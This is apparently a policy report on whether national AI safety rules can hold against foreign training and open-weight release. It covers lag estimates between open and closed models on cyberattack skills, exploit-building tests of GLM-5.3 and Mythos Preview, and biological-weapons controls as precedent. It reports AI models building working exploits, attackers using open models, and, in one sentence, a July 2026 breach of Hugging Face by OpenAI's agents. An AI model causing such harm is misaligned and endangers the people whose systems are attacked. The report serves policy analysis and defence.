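# Whether a government can make AI safety rules hold when models are trained abroad and weights are openly distributed

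## What a credible rule needs when AI crosses borders

AI safety rules are legal requirements that governments place on the people who build, publish or run AI systems, to prevent serious harm. Most law binds people and firms inside the country that made it, but AI development usually spans several countries. A developer may work in one country, buy chips from a second, rent data centres in a third and sell to customers almost everywhere. Some developers also publish the finished model as a file that anyone can copy. A government that wants its rules to hold therefore has to know which parts of this process it can enforce them on.

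A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and offers only hosted access, in which customers use the model over the internet while it runs on someone else's servers. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a range of release options between total secrecy and full publication, including hosted access that lets customers adjust a model without holding its weights. A derivative model is made by training published weights further or altering them in some other way.

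### One model from chip to product

Composer 2, a programming model from the American company Cursor, shows how many countries one model can pass through.

Cursor trained Composer 2 on NVIDIA B300 processors, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA designs its chips in the United States and relies on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan, which buy machines from ASML in the Netherlands. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) places these companies at the far upstream end of the industry. Akimitsu (2026) calculates in *Artificial Intelligence* that one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one firm performs close to 90% of the advanced packaging that AI processors need, and three firms supply nearly all the specialised memory. The few states that house these firms can require export licences, but other governments have almost no control at this stage.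 Even export licences only control a general-purpose input, and a chip shipment reveals little about how dangerous the eventual model will be.

Two companies trained the model in turn. Moonshot AI, which VentureBeat counts among the Chinese laboratories whose open models others build on, trained Kimi K2.5, a model with roughly one trillion parameters, and released it openly. Cursor then trained it further, spreading the main job over three regions for AI processors and four for ordinary ones. In one phase, the model attempted programming tasks on clusters in the United States and Europe, and Cursor adjusted the weights according to how well it did. Each cluster rebuilt the latest weights from compressed updates of a few gigabytes, which it fetched from shared cloud storage, so it needed no direct connection to the machines doing the training. A government with one of these clusters on its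 soil could inspect the building or order the operator to stop, but it would see only part of the run, and the rest might continue elsewhere.

After Moonshot released the weights, the Chinese government still had power over Moonshot, but no government had power over every copy. Governments could still reach the places where people obtain or run the model. Download sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, and cloud companies can decline to run it. Microsoft's catalogue page *FW Kimi K2.5* offers the Chinese model through Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses. So a regulator that cannot compel Moonshot might still be able to give instructions to Microsoft.

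Composer 2 is a derivative of Kimi K2.5. About a quarter of the computing power behind it went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training, a Cursor executive said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. The extra training raised the score on Cursor's internal set of programming tasks from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 to 61.3 for Composer 2, and on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, from 47.3 to 61.7. These are Cursor's own measurements, but a gain of that size means that a safety test of the base model would be weak evidence about the derivative.

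The final stage is the product. Any country where Cursor has an office or paying customers has some power over Cursor, but its regulators may not know which model the product is built on. eWeek reports that Cursor left Kimi out of the launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted references to it. Moonshot called the arrangement an authorised commercial partnership, so nobody was evading a rule. Still, the episode shows that a product can reach the market without its customers, or their governments, knowing where the underlying model came from.

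Most governments see only these last stages. Bengio and colleagues cite a count of notable models from 2024 in which the United States produced about 65% and China 24%.

### What makes a rule credible

A rule is credible when the people it binds expect the state to detect a breach, to be able to act, and to be willing to accept the consequences of acting. Credibility is easy to lose because all three conditions must hold at once. In a hypothetical case, a developer sees a 90% chance that the state will detect a breach, a 90% chance that it can then act, and a 20% chance that it will choose to. Multiplying these gives about a 16% chance of punishment. A firm that cared only about money would break the rule unless the penalty were more than six times what it stood to gain.

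Raising the penalty does not necessarily fix this. If the penalty is a ban from the national market, the state's own businesses also lose the product, and the more they would lose, the less likely the developer is to believe that the government will impose the ban. Governments tend to spend most of their drafting effort on the size of the fine, but the weak point may well be their willingness to impose it.

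Borders matter most for a government's ability to act on a rule. Legal texts often conflate this ability with the claim that a law applies abroad, which states make freely. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply according to where the user is, so they cover a company with no presence in the state if Californians can use its system. The European Union's AI Act also covers providers outside the Union when they intend the output of their systems for use inside it.

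The other is enforcement reach, a state's practical power to inspect, fine or stop someone. It is usually much narrower. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes lawyers in Italy and South Korea who wanted websites hosted in the United States to take down their citizens' content but had no leverage over the sites. A more ambitious Italian statute would not, by itself, have given an Italian court power over a server or bank account abroad. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), AI regulation has the same limit, since national rules bind foreign providers only when they sell into the territory or operate there.

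Some regulators limit their rules to what they can enforce. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) notes that the United Kingdom's competition authority applied a 2026 requirement on how AI services treat publishers' material only to services "shown to UK end users". Such a rule applies to fewer services, but firms have more reason to expect it to be enforced.

### The example rule and two governments

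A government might, for example, require that any model able to carry out serious cyberattacks unaided pass a government test before it is released. The rule would have to define "released", which could mean publishing the weights, opening hosted access, or both. It would also have to define whether "model" includes derivatives, and the Composer 2 figures suggest that a rule without them would miss a lot. Testing before release also requires someone to hand over the model while it is still private.

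The first case is a government whose country is home to frontier developers, the firms that build the most capable models. Their staff, offices and often their data centres are in its territory, so it can demand a developer's model, send inspectors and take the developer to court. It can therefore both detect violations and enforce its rules. Its willingness to do so is more doubtful, because every month of testing slows its own industry while foreign competitors carry on.

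The second government has no such developers and only imports models. It cannot order a test before release, because the release happens in another country. The rule can realistically mean only that nobody may offer an untested model in its territory. The government can ask a foreign developer for early access, accept another country's test results, or wait. If the developer publishes the weights, the government can download them and run the test itself, but by then everyone else can download them too.

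Importing governments' rules so far fit this pattern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 97 provisions in sector-specific instruments. Only 25 applied to model providers, and only four of those, three from Singapore and one from Britain, called for an evaluation of the model itself. None of the four was enforceable. The enforceable provisions all dealt with systems already running inside local organisations that a regulator supervises. This may partly reflect drafters' caution rather than a lack of power.

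### Three ways a national rule fails

Developers can relocate to avoid stricter rules, which Bengio and colleagues call regulatory arbitrage. This is mainly a problem for the government that hosts them, and predictions of it go further than the evidence. *Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes a warning that burdensome British rules would drive online platforms to move their servers abroad, but that is a forecast, and servers are easier to move than research teams. However, a firm may not have to leave entirely, because, as Ansari points out, a determined company can relocate the computers that run its model and keep everything else in place. The remedy is to make staying worth more than leaving, or to attach the duty to something that does not move with the firm, such as its customers. Under the example rule, a developer that went abroad would still have to pass a test before selling to anyone back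 home.

A foreign developer can also ignore the rule. If it was never in the country, a good business environment there gives it no reason to comply. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, observe that one company may freely publish, with minimal evaluation, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. To change that company's behaviour, a government has to withhold something the company wants or persuade its home government to act. The European Parliament has proposed withholding market access to enforce copyright. Models trained without regard to EU copyright rules, wherever the training took place, would be "barred from being placed or made available on the EU market". *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* describes this as a functional substitute for jurisdiction abroad. The proposal has no legal force, and its compatibility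 with world trade rules is unresolved. It also depends on the developer wanting access to the market. A laboratory that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe would lose little if excluded, although European firms that build on its model might lose a great deal.

The third failure occurs when copies of the weights have spread too widely to be recalled. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Their developers can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once. Licence terms offer limited help. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but users in China allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway. Legal responsibility also becomes hard to assign. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the question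 of what European regulators should do about a person who adapts a model for local use when its original training probably broke European data protection law. Regulators may be able to reach that person, but the probable violation happened earlier and elsewhere.

Once a model's weights are published, even a fully cooperative developer cannot retrieve the copies, so better incentives for the developer and threats to its market access come too late. The government has to act before publication. Afterward, it can only turn to the sites that distribute the model and the companies that run it, and strengthen the systems that an attacker would target. A large fine may discourage the next publication, but it does not affect the model already in circulation.

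### Prevention, delay and narrower access

A rule can be credible even if it is sometimes broken, depending on what the government has undertaken to achieve. If the example rule is meant to prevent anyone from obtaining an untested model with serious cyberattack abilities, one published copy defeats it. Success would require control over every developer in the world that can build such a model, which no single government has.

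The same rule could aim to narrow access. Bengio and colleagues judge that removing a model from hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, though motivated people can still find copies elsewhere. Removal therefore fails to prevent misuse, but it could be a fair result if the goal is to keep a capable attack tool away from most of the people who might misuse it. An importing government can credibly promise something of this kind, for example that banks and hospitals under its supervision will not run untested models.

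Or the rule could aim at delay, probably the most natural goal for a government that hosts frontier developers. Holding back a model for testing gives software companies time to repair the weaknesses it can exploit. How much that time helps depends on the lag, the months between a closed model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. If a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent model before the repairs are finished, the government has slowed its own developers and gained little protection.

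## Measuring how soon a restricted ability appears elsewhere

Evaluators' 2026 estimates of the lag for leading open-weight models range from about three months to about eight. Much of the spread comes from what each evaluator chose to measure, so an official who relies on one figure without checking how it was measured could easily plan for twice the time available.

### How evaluators measure lag

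*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the simplest method. It takes an open-weight model's score on a fixed set of tests, finds the first closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the months between the two releases. The hard parts are choosing the tests and deciding when two uncertain scores are close enough to count as a match.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations,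 which is a generous standard. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index at its release on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. On best estimates alone, Kimi had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini, so a closed model had surpassed its level at least five months earlier. But the uncertainty range around Kimi's score ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it may have equalled Gemini and several later models.

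Epoch gives two reasons why its four-month figure may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers train them more heavily for the public ones. The leading closed laboratories also do not always release their best models, so the index can miss the most capable ones. This omission matters a great deal for the example rule, because a model held back for testing would be missing from the public comparison.

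The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, measured only cyber skills. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long attack from beginning to end. The main range, a corporate network called "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

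The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compares models both overall and on cyber skills. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading models. The Chinese company Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar to a closed model from December 2025 in overall abilities, but to a model from February 2026 in cyber skills.

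GLM-5.2 is the best illustration of how much the method matters, because three evaluators reached five figures for the same model.

| Evaluator | What it measured | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | General ability, on the Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
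| CAISI | Cyber skills | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | about 6 months |
| AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | just under 7 months |

The two government evaluators agree closely where they measured the same thing. The lag is longest for long attacks, which also require a model to follow a plan over many steps. AISI treats its range results as the weaker evidence because it has few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

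The measured delay also depends on which model is chosen. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks, but on the main range it scored below a seven-month-old closed model that had not been the leading model when it was released. A government worried about the best available attack tool should track the leading open model, because an average over several models would be misleading.

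Estimates disagree even on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the overall lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag fell over a similar period, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Both may be right, since Chinese developers could be catching up on cyber skills while falling slightly further behind elsewhere.

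### When a short lag hides a large gap

A lag of a few months can separate models of very different ability. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that could build exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in a rerun. So when GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in June, it had matched a model that almost never managed this task. AISI cautioned that its measured lag of four to seven months was not a prediction of when an open model would make the same jump in ability as Mythos Preview.

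For a few weeks, the evidence suggested that restricted abilities would take a long time to appear elsewhere. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it together. On ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The Decoder reported that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target machine, while the most capable models reached it on about half the flaws. On the range "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American model. The two institutes did not estimate the lag in months. Kimi K3 did complete the whole range in one attempt out of ten, which only four publicly released closed models had done before,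 though the range has no defenders and sets off no alarms.

Zhipu's next model arrived four weeks later.

### The claim that an open model matched Mythos Preview in five months

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. Its foreword cites an unnamed American developer's claim that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits "at a level comparable to Mythos Preview". It adds that Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous for general release "just five months earlier". From this and other findings, the committees conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity.

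The unnamed developer is Anthropic, which makes Mythos Preview. Its researchers published their tests of the Zhipu model, GLM-5.3, on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Their "five months" runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview to their own article, so it is not a measured lag. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The interval from one release to the other is between four and five months, slightly shorter than the committees' figure.

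Whether GLM-5.3 "matched" Mythos Preview is less certain. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran both models through 410 attempts on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, a difference that could easily be chance. On one of Anthropic's internal tests, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of 100 tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed every time. For a rule on unaided attacks, the change from no successes to some matters more than the low rate. Some of the more striking results also involved people. In one, a smaller version of the model chained two known flaws into a working attack after eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention, at a cost of $20.40.

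Other measurements put GLM-5.3 further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* places it six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a separate cyber index, which Epoch built from about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits. Counting back from August would put it level with the closed frontier of January or February, before Mythos Preview. Zhipu's own figures also show it behind the current frontier at exploiting flaws. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company claimed a tie with Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but a much lower score at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%). Nobody had independently verified those scores. The exploitation scores also can't be compared with Anthropic's count of complete exploits, because ExploitBench gives credit for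 partial progress.

CAISI, which has no model to sell, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Both Anthropic and the committees cite this finding, but it ranks GLM-5.3 only against other open-weight models and does not establish parity with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic and the committees both have an interest in the five-month claim. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's. The committees compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, write that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap, and open their recommendations with a call to build an American alternative. These interests don't make the test results wrong. An open model appears to have equalled Mythos Preview on one respected exploit test within five months, and was probably six or seven months behind on a wider set of tests. A cautious planner would use five months, because an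 attacker needs only one method that works.

GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training, the further training that follows the first large run. A regulator who watched only for new large training runs would therefore have missed the improvement, which took about two months. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, also reports that cyber ability grew faster than the company expected.

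Open developers may rely on distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The House Homeland Security Committee cites federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security firm Graphistry suspected the same of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, though Zhipu did not respond to a request for comment. If open developers depended entirely on distillation, restricting access to a closed model should slow them down. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, and the lag hardly changed. This is a single case, and Zhipu could have learned from other American models that were on open sale, but it gives little reason to expect that restricting access alone will lengthen the lag by many months.

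### How widely people use open models

The lag determines when a restricted ability becomes available elsewhere. The lag's importance depends on how many people then use the ability, and nobody has a reliable count of users for open-weight models.

Download counts from sites such as Hugging Face are the easiest figures to find and perhaps the least informative. An automated system may fetch the same file every time it restarts, which inflates the count. The count can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers, or pass copies on without returning to the site.

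Counts of derivative models show whether people build on a model, but they miss derivatives that are never published or whose uploaders don't name the base model. Cursor kept its Composer 2 model closed, for example, so it would not appear. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that renamed derivatives are hard to trace. The committees nevertheless find Chinese open models "already widely used across the American economy". Their inquiry drew on several kinds of evidence, but it requested documents from only three companies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer Anysphere, which are too few to show how common the use of these models is.

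Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many models, comes closer to measuring actual use, but it leaves out everyone who buys access directly from a model's developer or runs the weights on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers compare prices before each request, so they probably favour cheap open models more than large companies do.

All of these counts are least reliable for the users a safety rule is mainly aimed at. An attacker has good reason to run the weights privately, where no download site or marketplace can record the use. A government can use the counts to estimate roughly how much disruption restricting a model would cause, but they are almost useless for measuring misuse.

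### Whether the model made the difference

Evidence of misuse has to come from incidents. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, for automated penetration testing (trial attacks normally used to find weaknesses).

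This shows that an open model was part of the attack, but not that the attack would have failed without one. The tool itself may have supplied much of the skill, or the banks may have shared a weakness that any competent intruder could have used. The speed is consistent with automation, but also with a single flaw in software that all the victims ran. It also matters whether the attacker ran downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's hosted service, because DeepSeek could have cut off a hosted customer.

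DeepSeek V4 Pro was well short of the frontier in AISI's range tests. If the attacker in the South Korean case used that model or an older DeepSeek model, the breaches required far less ability than Mythos Preview has, and the example rule, which covers only serious attacks carried out unaided, might not have applied to the model. The model's advantages for the attacker may have been low cost and privacy. A full run on "The Last Ones" cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that unmonitored access to a nearly leading model changes more for attackers than the peak ability of a model they cannot get. The South Korean case is consistent with his argument but too thinly documented to prove it.

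The security company CrowdStrike found attacks in 14 countries, which raises the same problem on a larger scale. The number of countries shows how far the attackers spread, but an investigator would need a comparison to attribute that spread to the model. This could be the same group's rate of attacks before it had the model, or the steps at which the model succeeded after people had failed.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 breach by OpenAI's agents. In the same article, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree largely about how fast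 defenders can adapt, which also determines whether a delay in release is worthwhile.

### How much time the example rule buys

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model in month 0 and the example rule delays its release. Defenders need three months with the model to find and repair the flaws it could exploit. A foreign laboratory will publish an equivalent open-weight model after a lag of four, six or eight months, roughly the range of the 2026 estimates.

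Without the rule, the developer releases the model at once. Attackers and defenders start together, and attackers have three months before systems are repaired. If the developer's own safeguards keep attackers out, this period is shorter and the rule adds less. With the rule, the result depends on when defenders get access, which may not be when the public does. The spare time is the lag, minus the month in which defenders start, minus the three months they need for repairs.

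| Lag | Defenders start in month 0 | Defenders start in month 2 | Defenders start in month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month to spare | 1 month exposed | 3 months exposed |
| 6 months | 3 months to spare | 1 month to spare | 1 month exposed |
| 8 months | 5 months to spare | 3 months to spare | 1 month to spare |

The order of work within the testing period can matter as much as the period's length. If defenders start at once, the rule removes all three months of exposure at every one of these lags. A longer lag then adds a margin for error but no further protection, and holding the model back after month 3 costs the developer money without making these systems safer. If the government spends the first two months on its own tests before letting defenders in, a four-month lag is too short to remove all the exposure.

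The rule doesn't help when an equivalent open model is already public before testing begins. It helps very little when defenders get no access during the three-month hold, because vulnerable systems go unrepaired in that time. Attackers have to wait until the model or its foreign equivalent appears, but the harm is only delayed, not reduced. To reduce it, the rule has to come with some form of staged access for defenders.

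The calculation assumes that the foreign laboratory's lag runs from month 0 whether or not anyone releases the American model. A laboratory that depends on distillation would have to wait for the release, so each month of withholding the model might delay it by up to a month. After the GLM-5.3 case, a government should not rely on this possible extra delay in its plans.

Three months is also a convenient figure, and some defenders are much quicker. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after gaining access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. But a fix protects nobody until users install it, and in the meantime it shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight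 of them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had also built exploits from Firefox fixes, using ones that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It produced attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each.

The three months therefore have to cover the time until the repair is installed, and for many organisations three months is too optimistic. A hospital network that needs nine months would be exposed for five months if the lag is four months, and for one month even if the lag is eight. Every lag estimated in 2026 is too short for such an organisation. A government that wants to protect it would have to speed up repairs, since it cannot lengthen the lag by itself.

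### What a government should track

Averages from published reports are too coarse for this purpose, and they arrive late. A government running the example rule would do better to keep its own record of a few things:

- The date on which any open-weight model first passes the threshold in the rule, using the rule's own test and with the model's safeguards removed. Speed matters here. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 22 days after release, which is a sizeable part of a four-month lag.
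- The shortest recent lag for each dangerous ability, together with the difference in scores between the best open and closed models. A widening difference may mean that the next match will take longer, but Kimi K3's poor results in July were no guide to August.
- Planned releases. Zhipu gave two weeks' notice of GLM-5.3's weights, and the House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, which would lengthen the lag for reasons unrelated to skill.
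- What a successful attack costs with open models, including the human time. A falling price can bring in new attackers while the best available ability stays the same.
- The time that supervised organisations take to install a repair. The slowest hospitals and banks matter more than the average, because attackers can choose their targets.
- For each serious incident, which model the attacker used, who was hosting it, and which steps the attacker could not have managed without it. Investigators will often be unable to answer the last question, and the record should show when they could not.

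## How controls on biological materials and research have held

Governments have spent half a century trying to keep dangerous pathogens away from people who would misuse them, starting with a treaty. The task resembles the one they now face with AI because laboratories, suppliers and research funders operate in many countries, and nearly all their work is legitimate.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Soviet programme

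The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban therefore depends on purpose, so a laboratory may keep a lethal pathogen for vaccine work but not for a weapons programme. Each government enforces the ban on its own territory. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Prior (2026), in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*, notes that no independent body inspects the treaty's 189 parties.

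The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Convention and then broke it. It used a network of nominally civilian institutes, called Biopreparat, to hide the expansion of a weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials soon suspected the cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and no outsider had a right to enter the plant. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the Convention took effect.

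A rule is credible only if violations can be detected and others are able and willing to respond. The Convention was weak on all three. Evidence of Soviet violations came from an accident and a defector, Pasechnik. Nobody could force an inspection on a state with a veto. Even after Pasechnik's account, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow largely in private, partly because they wanted other negotiations to succeed.

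Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried for years to agree on inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI developers could raise the same objection to inspectors in their data centres.

The first half of the American argument has some support from the treaty on chemical weapons, which does have inspectors. Inspectors are much better at checking what a state has declared than at finding what it has hidden. Syria declared 26 sites connected with its chemical weapons. According to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*, information given to the inspectors suggests that more than 100 others may have been involved. Some of these may prove irrelevant, but the inspectors are only now planning to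 visit them all, after the old government fell and the new one agreed to cooperate.

The treaty's effect on states that kept to it is hard to estimate. It gives governments an agreed standard for accusing one another, and no state openly defends having biological weapons. However, the United States renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty existed, so some of the restraint had other causes. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must cover the full range of threats, including those that AI makes possible. Wider coverage alone would not give anyone the power to inspect a suspect laboratory.

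### The Australia Group's shared export lists

The Australia Group tries to limit the supply of materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons through ordinary trade with Western companies. Its members agree on common lists of pathogens, toxins and dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and weapons uses. Each government then requires its exporters to get a licence before shipping anything on the lists.

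The Group has no treaty and no penalties of its own. Licensing offices and customs services in the member states enforce its controls. Members tell each other when they refuse a licence, and they agree to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. Otherwise, a buyer refused by one member could place the same order with a company in another member state.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) puts the Group's membership at 43, including most Western allies. A buyer can still go outside the Group, because China and Russia do not belong and companies outside it sell much of the same laboratory equipment. Shared lists probably make a weapons programme slower and more expensive, and other members learn from a refusal that someone is trying to buy. Members can count the licences they refuse, but they rarely find out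 what a refused buyer did next, and nobody can say how many programmes the lists have stopped.

Information is harder to license than equipment. In 2012 the Dutch government told the virologist Ron Fouchier that he needed an export licence to publish his research on the spread of bird flu between mammals. He applied under protest, received the licence and published. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether publication needs a licence. The government could intervene only because Fouchier worked in the Netherlands and had not yet published. The question mostly does not arise under American export law, which exempts information already available to the public.

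### How export controls can hold up safety testing

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that American export controls, which exist partly to stop the spread of biological weapons, may be increasing that risk. They are concerned about how the controls affect testing AI models for dangerous biological knowledge.

The difficulty comes from the American doctrine of deemed exports, which treats giving controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's country. Testers try to find out whether a model will give dangerous biological information, so their prompts, the model's answers and their reports may all count as controlled. Many of the best specialists are foreign. An American tester who shows results to a British colleague in the same office could therefore need a licence, which can take a month or more. Developers often finish testing within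 weeks, so a developer that needs a licence can postpone the release, exclude the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

How serious this is depends on which rules apply. The Commerce Department, which controls dual-use items, lets exporters share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group countries without a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this exemption may be enough for a laboratory whose foreign staff come mainly from those countries. The State Department's arms rules, which cover agents designed or modified for military use, are much stricter. They require authorisation for almost any transfer of controlled data, and their exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia do not cover information about biological agents. Both departments can issue licences that last several years, so a developer that plans ahead could avoid much of the delay.

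The article documents no case of a developer dropping a test because of these rules. Its best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 submission to the White House, which listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. OpenAI would benefit from looser rules, but it would have little reason to invent this particular complaint.

Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the controls, but they propose written guidance and a narrow exemption for approved testers, with staff screening, record-keeping and audits. They point out that a developer might breach export law if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, which is a reason to test carefully.

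The example rule would face the same problem. A government that tests models for cyberattack skills needs to share its findings with allies, especially those that import models and rely on another country's results. If its own export law controls those findings, the government has to write an exemption that allows sharing at the same time as it writes the test.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

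Biologists rarely copy DNA out of an organism when they can buy it. They send a supplier a sequence, written as a string of letters, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Screening means checking these orders before production.

When a university laboratory orders synthetic DNA, the supplier first confirms who the customer is, then uses software to compare the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. Most orders match nothing of concern and go straight to production. Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if there is a match, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. Under the newest American policy, the supplier must also report flagged orders and keep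 its records for at least eight years.

The software misses some sequences it should flag and flags some it should not. Since August 2025 the American standards agency, NIST, has supported a monthly test with 1,000 sequences, of which 200 should be flagged, 200 should not, and 600 are ungraded. Suppliers run the sequences through their own systems and return the results for scoring. The test measures how well suppliers recognise sequences, but not how well they investigate customers, and a supplier that never screens has no reason to take part.

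#### Why one supplier matters so much

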